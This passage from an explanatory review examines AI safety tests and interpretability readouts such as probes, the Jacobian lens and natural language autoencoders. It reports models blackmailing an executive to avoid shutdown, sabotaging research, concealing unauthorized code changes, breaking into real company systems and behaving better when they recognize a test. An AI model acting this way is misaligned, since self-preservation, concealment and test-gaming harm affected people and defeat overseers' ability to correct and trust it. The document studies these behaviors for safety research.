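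The copies were then almost impossible to tell apart by their refusals. Over three runs of HarmBench's 320 requests, each of the six kinds of copy gave at most four harmful answers out of 960.

To compare the copies internally, the researchers used a method that translates a layer's activations into words. They listed the 20 highest-ranked words at four points in each answer, for 800 prompts covering eight categories of harm. Another language model, which wasn't told which copy the words came from, labeled each word by whether it named a harmful goal or a means of reaching one. In the middle and later layers, the copies with a harmful history had more of these harm-related words on average.

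Yang and colleagues then trained both copies on harmful examples to see how quickly each copy stopped refusing. The last two columns give the attack success rate after 200 examples.

| Model size | Extra hazardous words per list of 20 | Safety training only | Harmful training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.072 | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 4B | 0.106 | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| 7B | 0.066 | 43.3% | 47.3% |

The internal difference is small, about one extra word in every 9 to 15 lists, but it was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and harm category. The difference in behavior is clearest for the 4B model, and even there it had disappeared after 1,000 examples, when both copies gave harmful answers about 41% of the time. At 7B, the results varied between runs by seven or eight points, so a four-point gap could easily be chance.

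The measured size of the internal difference also depends on the method. A simpler way of translating activations, run once per model size, showed no difference at 0.5B and a smaller difference than the main method at the other sizes. A third method, which used the same translation for both copies, gave a difference at 4B about two and a half times as large as the main method did.

The study leaves some other explanations open. Yang and colleagues matched the copies on how often they refused, but not on how they worded their refusals. Three of the four measurements come from partway through an answer, so some of the internal difference could come from the wording. The copies with a harmful history had also trained for longer. A third copy that first trained on 1,000 harmless examples would help show whether the harmful content was responsible. The later harmful examples came from the same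 set of 1,000 that these copies had already seen, so their faster relearning is unsurprising.

The experiment is good evidence that a model's history can leave traces that a refusal score doesn't detect, but weaker evidence that those traces make a model more dangerous.

### Robust by accident

A model might also pass a test because it doesn't detect what the test is about. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) examined whether language models back away from settled science when a user doubts it. Cheon collected 135,000 responses from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B to questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. The users' messages ranged from neutral to strongly skeptical.

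In single exchanges about climate change, none of the models backed away from the scientific consensus. Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly skeptical, and Qwen used somewhat more. Mistral hardly changed, so it would look best on a test of steadiness.

Cheon then trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether the user had been neutral or strongly skeptical. The best probe was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. A more flexible probe scored 46% on Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral stays steady because it largely fails to represent the user's skepticism, and calls this accidental robustness.

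That conclusion is stronger than the data support. An accuracy of 72% is reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing, so Mistral's activations do contain some information about the user's stance. The published confidence intervals also correspond to only 50 examples per model. A layer of Mistral has thousands of activations, and a probe trained on so few examples can miss information that is there.

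The causal evidence is weak too. Cheon took Llama's activations from a neutral conversation and inserted them into the skeptical version to see whether the neutral behavior would return. It returned for half of the items, and for 83% of those on which behavior had differed between the two versions. But the result was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.39), and Cheon had no clean positive control, a case where the method was sure to produce an effect. Cheon also ran the experiment only on Llama, so it couldn't test the explanation for Mistral.

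In five-turn conversations where the user grew more skeptical, Mistral became more assertive about the science, by 0.17 points on a scale that goes up to 3. Qwen lost 0.22 points, the most of the three models, although probes had perfectly separated skeptical from neutral users from its activations. Someone who used the probes to predict which model would hold its position would have picked the wrong one. Cheon cautions that this part of the study used few items.

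The most worrying result came from measuring behavior alone. When users were skeptical, Llama rebutted climate myths more strongly but vaccine myths more weakly. Its average over a five-turn climate conversation also hid two opposite changes: its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 points and its corrections of myths strengthened by 0.50, but the average fell by only 0.09.

### Does an internal difference matter?

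Harm comes from what a model does, so if two models would behave identically in every situation they will ever encounter, a difference in their activations doesn't make either one more dangerous. An internal difference matters for safety only if it predicts behavior that the test missed.

Hazardous words in a model's activations aren't by themselves a sign that the model is dangerous. A model has to represent phishing to recognize a request for help with it, and Yang and colleagues make a similar point about human experts, who understand risks and still act safely. Their method tries to separate recognizing a danger from representing a means of causing it, but it uses a language model to make that distinction one word at a time. Human annotators checked only whether the words were relevant to the harm.

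The internal difference may have predicted how the copies would respond to more training, but the evidence is weak. The 4B model had the largest gap on both measures and the 7B model had the smallest. With only three sizes, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. Yang and colleagues describe a much better test, which compares the internal gap in each category of harm with later behavior on 400 reserved prompts, but they don't report its result.

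A developer has more reason to care about differences that appear only after further training if its customers can train the model. A company that serves one fixed model may need to know only how that model behaves.

A stronger argument for looking inside a model is that, according to Barez and colleagues, behavioral safety measures aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while keeping different goals. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal such a model, because it would pass them too. Internal evidence would therefore be valuable, but researchers still have to show that a particular readout can provide it. So far, testing models in more kinds of situations has produced the clearest examples of equal scores with unequal safety.

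### Training for the test

One such example began with a test Anthropic published in 2025. The test gave models a goal inside a fictional company and a chance to reach it by doing harm, such as blackmailing an executive who planned to shut the model down. In one version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). The figure doesn't estimate everyday behavior, because Anthropic deliberately blocked the harmless ways to reach the goal.

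Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. The obvious one was to write thousands of similar scenarios and train the model on responses in which it resisted the temptation. They also tried training it on conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faces the temptation and the model gives advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

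| Further training | Misbehavior on the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behavior | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with responses that also discuss ethics | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that data | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last two copies have about the same score. But Kutasov and colleagues ran a broader automated audit that resembled neither dataset, and the copy trained to give advice did best overall. Training on scenarios like the tests hadn't reduced misbehavior on the held-out measures. The advice dataset was also about one twenty-eighth the size of the other dataset.

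This result answers the section's question more directly than the internal studies do, because the two copies started as the same model and tied on one measure of behavior but differed on another. It is also a Goodhart effect, since training on cases like the test improved the score much more than the property it was supposed to measure. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

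Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the same tests without being trained on similar scenarios. The two models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

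Even small changes to a scenario can change how a model behaves. On a test of whether the model would sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training had tied good behavior partly to the character of Claude, and that when the model played another character, it fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI.

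New scenarios continue to reveal new failures. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic published a follow-up that looked for misbehavior across a wide range of simulated jobs and found agents altering records and hiding changes to code. In one scenario, Exame reports, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized changes to a research project in 19 of 20 runs and concealed them in 11. The researchers chose scenarios to find failures and ran each model only 20 times, so they warn against using the results to rank models' safety.

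The audit that exposed the difference between the two copies is also a test, so it could lose its value in the same way if developers began training on cases like those it contains. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that it covers a limited set of failures and that a score of zero doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere.

### Models that recognize a test

Safety scores can also mislead because a model might behave better than usual when it detects that someone is checking its conduct. Most tests of knowledge don't share this weakness, since a model has no obvious reason to answer differently when it detects, for example, a mathematics test.

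Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group and 0.5 for random guessing.

Recognizing a test doesn't have to change a model's behavior. If it does, the effect on the score can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations of some kind, never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and recognizes 80% of tests. Its measured rate is

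$$(1 - 0.8) \times 5\% = 1\%$$

A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test might misbehave in 1% of tests but 5% of the time in use. A model that never recognizes tests and misbehaves 1% of the time everywhere would get the same score, but it would misbehave one-fifth as often in use.

A model may also know a particular test from its training data, which is a form of contamination. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose first stage of training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Later models don't have that protection, and Anthropic has said that knowing about the test might have influenced their scores of zero. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers from its own models, lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

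A model's belief that it is in a test can make it look safer, but it can also contribute to real harm, as it did in four cases described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In these cases, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

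### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can also rise because models are becoming more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined many models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of general capability, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

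Suppose a safety score has a correlation of 0.9 with general capability. A model one standard deviation more capable than average would be expected to score 0.9 standard deviations above average on safety, even if its developer had done no extra safety work. To learn whether the safety work helped, a tester would have to compare the model with others of similar capability.

A safety benchmark may still measure safety even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more repeats fewer misconceptions, and one that understands requests better may be better at spotting dangerous ones. But capability also increases the harm a model could do. If a new model gives harmful help half as often but each harmful answer enables ten times as much harm, its safety score improves while the expected harm grows fivefold.

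### What a clean result can support

How much should a good result on a safety test reassure anyone? A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, says that it depends on how reliably the test detects misalignment. Let *p* be the probability that a model is misaligned before the test, and *r* the probability that the test catches a misaligned model. If aligned models always pass, the probability that a model is misaligned after passing is

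$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

With *p* at 10%, the results are as follows.

| Chance that the test catches a misaligned model | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

Two models with identical clean results can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust. According to Redwood Research, a test would be less reliable if the model could evade detection, or if training had accidentally made its misbehavior harder to detect without removing it. Kutasov and colleagues describe the second risk.

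Nobody knows the true value of *r* for current models, since that would require knowing which ones are misaligned. The search for the cybersecurity incidents suggests how hard that is to find out. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents, but later found that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. It searched about 481 million transcripts only after that, and found no others as serious. These break-ins had already happened and left records, which should make them easier to find than a disposition that a model hasn't yet acted on.

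Anthropic's *Risk Report* uses more than test results to conclude that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It argues that severe misalignment is unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, how the current ones were trained, and an alignment assessment. It also argues that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment had gone unnoticed.

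METR examined that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

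Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions while the company was reviewing their work.

The reason a model's risk is low matters as much as agreement that it is low. If the risk were low because of alignment training, a more capable model with the same alignment might be about as safe. If it is low because the model's capabilities are limited, there is less reason for reassurance with each more capable model, even if every alignment score stays the same.

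## What can be read from a model's activations?

A safety test can't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. The difference might show in the activations, so researchers have developed several ways of reading them. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

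$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and *p* is the probability that the input has the property of interest.

### How to build a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether harmful requests can be identified from a model's activations. They run the model on requests labeled harmful or harmless and save one layer's activations at the last token of each, by which point the model has processed the whole request. Real layers have thousands of activations, but imagine one with two. Three harmful requests give (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4), and three harmless ones give (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3).

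Neither activation alone separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones, because values of 2 and 3 occur in both groups. But the second activation is larger than the first in every harmful request and smaller in every harmless one. Training finds this pattern by choosing the **w** and *b* that give the correct labels high probability, with a penalty on large weights. With a suitable penalty, the result is **w** = (−2, 2) and *b* = 0. The probe gives each harmful request a probability of σ(2), or 0.88, of being harmful, and each harmless one 0.12. Without the penalty, the weights would grow forever, because larger weights would always give the correct labels of these six examples a higher probability.

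A language model has dozens of layers, so the researcher fits a probe to each and keeps the one that does best on held-out requests. Finally, the researcher tests that probe on requests not used to fit it or to choose the layer.

| New request | Activations | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (2, 4) | 0.98 |
| Harmful | (3, 3.5) | 0.73 |
| Harmful | (1, 0.8) | 0.40 |
| Harmless | (2, 2.2) | 0.60 |
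| Harmless | (4, 3) | 0.12 |
| Harmless | (3, 1) | 0.02 |

The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If the probe flags every request that scores above 0.5, its accuracy is only 67%.

Some researchers skip the fitting and subtract one group's average activations from the other's. In the example, this gives (2, 3) − (3, 2) = (−1, 1), which points in the same direction as **w**.

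Measures such as effective rank describe the overall shape of a model's activations, whereas a probe tests for one property the researcher has chosen. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that used probes to find information such as grammatical categories and sentence length. They caution that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of such information.

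### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) use probes to test whether language models contain more factual knowledge than their outputs express. They measure knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe that reads the activations for a question and a candidate answer. If the probe ranks more pairs correctly than any output-based score, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

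One of the questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table shows three ways of scoring Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second is the probability that it says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Generating it | Saying "True" | Probe |
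|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe's ranking is perfect, even though it gives every answer less than an even chance of being right.

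Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe beat the best output-based score for every model and kind of question, by an average of 40% in relative terms. For example, if outputs ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a probe that did 40% better would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

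For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts. In those cases, the probe can't simply have been ranking answers by how likely the model was to give them.

The practical gain was much smaller. Average accuracy was 23.7% when the researchers used the probe to pick the best of the 1,000 sampled answers, 22.3% when they picked the most probable sampled answer, and 21.2% when the models answered normally. Gemma had the largest gap but gained only one point. Accuracy depends only on the top answer, while the knowledge measure counts every pair. A probe also can't be used to pick a correct answer that the model never produces. When the researchers added the missing correct answers by hand, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%.

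This knowledge may not be truly hidden. To count as hidden, the probe must beat every possible output-based score, and the study tested only three. The gap between the probe and these scores was small for Llama, mainly because Llama did well when asked to verify answers, so better prompts might narrow the gap for other models too. The probe also learned from labeled answers, an advantage the output-based scores didn't have. Still, the results show that activations contain usable information about answers, and that several common ways of reading the output miss it.

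### Signs of deception

Hidden intentions are harder to detect, because researchers need examples of deception to train a probe on. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one probe on instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

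The researchers still judged this too weak to serve as a robust defense. If deception is as rare as other serious dangers, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than correct flags.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes an even simpler probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It uses the difference between the model's activations for the answers "Yes" and "No" to a single question, "Are you being deceptive?" Because of their experimental results, the researchers treated activations closer to "No" as the sign of deception, not those closer to "Yes" as one would expect. This may be because a deceptive model might be expected to answer "No". The wording of a probe's training question isn't enough to establish what the probe detects.

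### Harmful actions by agents

An agent can cause harm through an action that looks innocent by itself. Suppose a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it. The payment goes to the right company for the right amount, but the user never authorized it. Developers often use a guard model, a separate language model that labels content as safe or unsafe, but most guards are trained to judge messages rather than actions.

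In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested three guards on pairs of records in which the messages and the agent's final action were identical. Only the description of the tool the agent used differed, which made the action safe in one record and unsafe in the other. All three guards gave the unsafe record the higher score no more often than chance. But by comparing average activations, Jiao and Anderson found a direction inside the guards that ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly, and up to 98% in ordinary language models.

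The researchers also made the same edits to a tool that the agent never used. The signal then fell to near chance, so it wasn't simply a reaction to the edited text. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker near the output. Openly harmful content, such as a dangerous request, had its own direction, almost at right angles to the one for unsafe tool use. A probe trained only on harmful content could therefore miss unsafe actions.

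Jiao and Anderson then trained probes on six collections of agent records. They scored each system by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for unsafe and safe records. The F1 score for unsafe records is high only if the system finds most of them and most of the records it flags are unsafe. The table also includes a readout that combines activations from many layers.

| System | Collections used to train the readouts, new records | Collections left out of training |
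|---|---|---|
| Best existing guard | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe on Qwen3 4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Multi-layer readout on Qwen3 4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Multi-layer readout on Llama 3.1 8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |

The probes' large lead over existing guards nearly vanishes on unfamiliar collections, and on Llama the probes fall behind. When the researchers fine-tuned all of Qwen3 4B on the same records, it scored 84.2, 3.5 points higher than the probe. Most of the probe's lead therefore came from training on similar records, and ordinary fine-tuning can provide the same benefit.

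The probe's clearer advantage is that it is smaller and faster to train. It has 5,121 adjustable numbers, while fine-tuning adjusts billions, and it took 0.36 hours to train, compared with 2.11 for fine-tuning. Adding the multi-layer readout to the fine-tuned models also raised their scores by 2.3 points for Qwen and 1.2 for Llama.

### Recognizing danger before answering

Another way to read activations is to look for words that a model has ready but hasn't written. The last step of a language model turns the final layer's activations into a score for every token. Applying that step directly to an earlier layer's activations often works badly, because the layers in between would still have changed them. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, estimates the effect of those layers before applying the last step.

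For each layer ℓ, the method measures how a small change in the activations there would change the final activations, **h**_L, and averages the results over many texts and positions. This gives a matrix, which the lens applies before the usual last step:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{L,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}} \qquad\qquad \text{lens}_\ell(\mathbf{h}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h})\right)$$

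If raising one activation by 0.01 typically raises a certain final activation by 0.03, the matrix entry connecting them is 3. $W_U$ converts final activations into token scores, "norm" rescales the activations as the model normally would, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The average includes effects on the same position *t* and on later positions *t*′, so the result is a list of words the model could use later, not just a prediction of the next one.

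*J-space* is the part of a model's activations that the lens can read as words in this way. In an example from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inside of language models, the model Qwen is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing any reasoning, and the lens is meant to reveal unspoken intermediate steps such as "spider".

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) used the lens to measure whether models recognize danger before they start answering. They ran each model on 313 dangerous requests and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as those that use violent words for an ordinary purpose. At the last token of each request, they took the lens's top 100 tokens in every layer and counted those on a list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality. Their main measure, SafetyAUC, is the AUROC when this count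 is used to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

Each model also answered the dangerous requests, and another model graded the answers for harm. The table compares the original 16-bit models with copies compressed to 4 bits.

| Model | SafetyAUC, 16-bit | SafetyAUC, 4-bit | Harmful answers, 16-bit | Harmful answers, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
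| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B with refusal removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

The model with refusal removed has a low SafetyAUC, which is evidence that the measure depends on the model and not only on the wording of the requests. It is weaker evidence that this model fails to recognize danger, because the word list includes words for refusing. Removing a model's tendency to refuse would lower the count even if the model still recognized every dangerous request. Prosvirnin and colleagues mention an earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

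A model with a high SafetyAUC can still give harmful answers. Four of the models score between 0.973 and 0.979, but their rates of harmful answers range from 2% to 35%. The 35% figure may be partly due to grading errors. That model was trained to offer a safe alternative instead of refusing outright, and the researchers suspect that the grader misclassified its longer answers as harmful instructions.

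Compression to 8 bits changed SafetyAUC by at most 0.011. At 4 bits it fell noticeably only for Qwen3 1.7B, whose rate of harmful answers also fell slightly. A combined measure that takes account of words suggesting willingness to comply worsened at 4 bits for all three ordinary Qwen models, but none of them gave more harmful answers. Prosvirnin and colleagues propose their method as a way to notice damage before it affects behavior. These results don't include an example of that, although a decline in the signal might still matter under attacks that the study didn't try.

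Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions in a text add a lot of noise to the lens's average. Their version of the lens groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group and gives little weight to the groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

### Predicting which answers are robust

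It would be useful to learn from a model's activations whether the model would still answer correctly if someone changed the question. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) proposed a contest to test this on olympiad mathematics. An entry receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, and must predict whether the model will also solve the changed versions.

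To create those versions, mathematicians turn each solution into a short program. For example, one problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for the length of a segment, so the organizers can change the sides and use the program to calculate the new answer. They label a correct answer as not robust if the model fails on most of the changed versions, and leave out unclear cases. They planned to use 150 training problems and 30 private test problems, with at least eight models.

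Predicting what a model does next is a good test of internal readouts because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the activations. The organizers' first attempts show how hard it is. On one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe reached an accuracy of 58%, give or take 7.5 points, when guessing would give 50%. A classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned reached 69%, give or take 10. Confidence may be the better guide for the same reason that small margins predict which answers flip under compression.

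The contest scores entries by accuracy, on 240 test cases if there are eight models. An entry with 70% accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the cases were independent. The error is probably larger in practice, because each problem appears in eight cases. Entries may also use the model's behavior, so a winning score alone wouldn't prove that activations were needed.

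### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only what someone has trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for describing an activation in words without first choosing what to look for. The method uses two copies of the language model being studied. The *verbalizer* receives the activation from one layer at one token and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The *reconstructor* receives only this description and outputs an estimate of the original activation.

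If the reconstructor succeeds, the description must have contained much of the information. The researchers measure this by

$$\text{fraction explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

where **ĥ** is the reconstruction and **h̄** is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

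At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because a language model doesn't normally receive activations as input. The researchers therefore first train it to summarize the text the model was processing, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that allow better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. This raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

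This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could invent a private code. The researchers checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Editing a description provides a stronger check. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a note in its instructions offered a reward for even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The verbalizer's description of its activations, however, included the reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations.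 Odd answers became more common. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward and didn't just promote certain words. A similar edit, meant to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Some statements can be checked against the text the model was processing, and the researchers found false ones at a "substantial rate" that stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. General statements were more reliable than specific ones. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer got the subject right but named a source that the text didn't mention. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. It is unclear how far these patterns apply to statements about a model's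 reasoning, which can't be checked against the text.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use it more cautiously, to suggest explanations that they then test by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the method's descriptions suggested that the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker long before it answered. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

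### Unspoken recognition of a test

Researchers can also use the method to look for signs that a model recognizes a safety test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

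Checking 50 descriptions per response makes false alarms more likely. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentions a test, about 5% of responses will be flagged. The researchers therefore checked 50 transcripts of real coding work. Two (4%) were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so results only slightly above 5% mean little.

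Better evidence comes from experiments that changed how test-like a situation was. When the researchers rewrote test questions to sound more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations. It also rose and fell as expected when they adjusted the model's internal representation of being tested. But on the blackmail test, where the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, the measure gave a lower estimate of awareness than the model's written statements did. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare situations, not to estimate how often a model recognizes a test.

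They also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models. An AI agent had to find the cause of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents given the descriptions could do this without seeing the training data, which they couldn't do reliably with earlier tools. Descriptions from a later layer, however, mentioned individual habits but not their shared cause. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered model, so some of the answer may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations.

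### Asking questions about activations

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, such as what language a text is in. To train one, researchers need activations for which they already know the answer. They might instruct a model to discuss quantum mechanics, take activations from later in the conversation and train the oracle to predict what the model will discuss.

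An oracle is convenient when a researcher knows what to ask, but the question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the question changed their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a model that had deliberately given a wrong answer about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers had trained the oracles on a small, narrow set of questions, so better training might reduce such errors. They also found that a verbalizer was a good starting point for an oracle, but a simpler method, training a model to reproduce the text just before an activation, often did about as well.

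### Monitors in use

Developers have become more interested in activations as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

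According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but these tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. That assessment fits the published evidence, since the tools' descriptions can be wrong about facts that anyone can check.

An unreliable monitor can still be worth adding to others. Suppose a monitor that reads outputs misses 10% of harmful actions, and one that reads activations misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 4% of harmful actions get past both. If the activation monitor misses everything the output monitor misses, the figure stays at 10%. A developer therefore needs to know how often the two monitors miss the same actions, as well as how accurate each one is.

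## Do internal measurements fail in the same ways as accuracy?

Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy or AUROC on a sample of labeled activations, so the probe's score can mislead them in the same ways as a model's accuracy. The sample may be too small, or the probe may rely on a shortcut that fails on other data. A problem specific to probes is that they learn from labeled examples, so a probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations.

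### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this. They studied probes that read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label.

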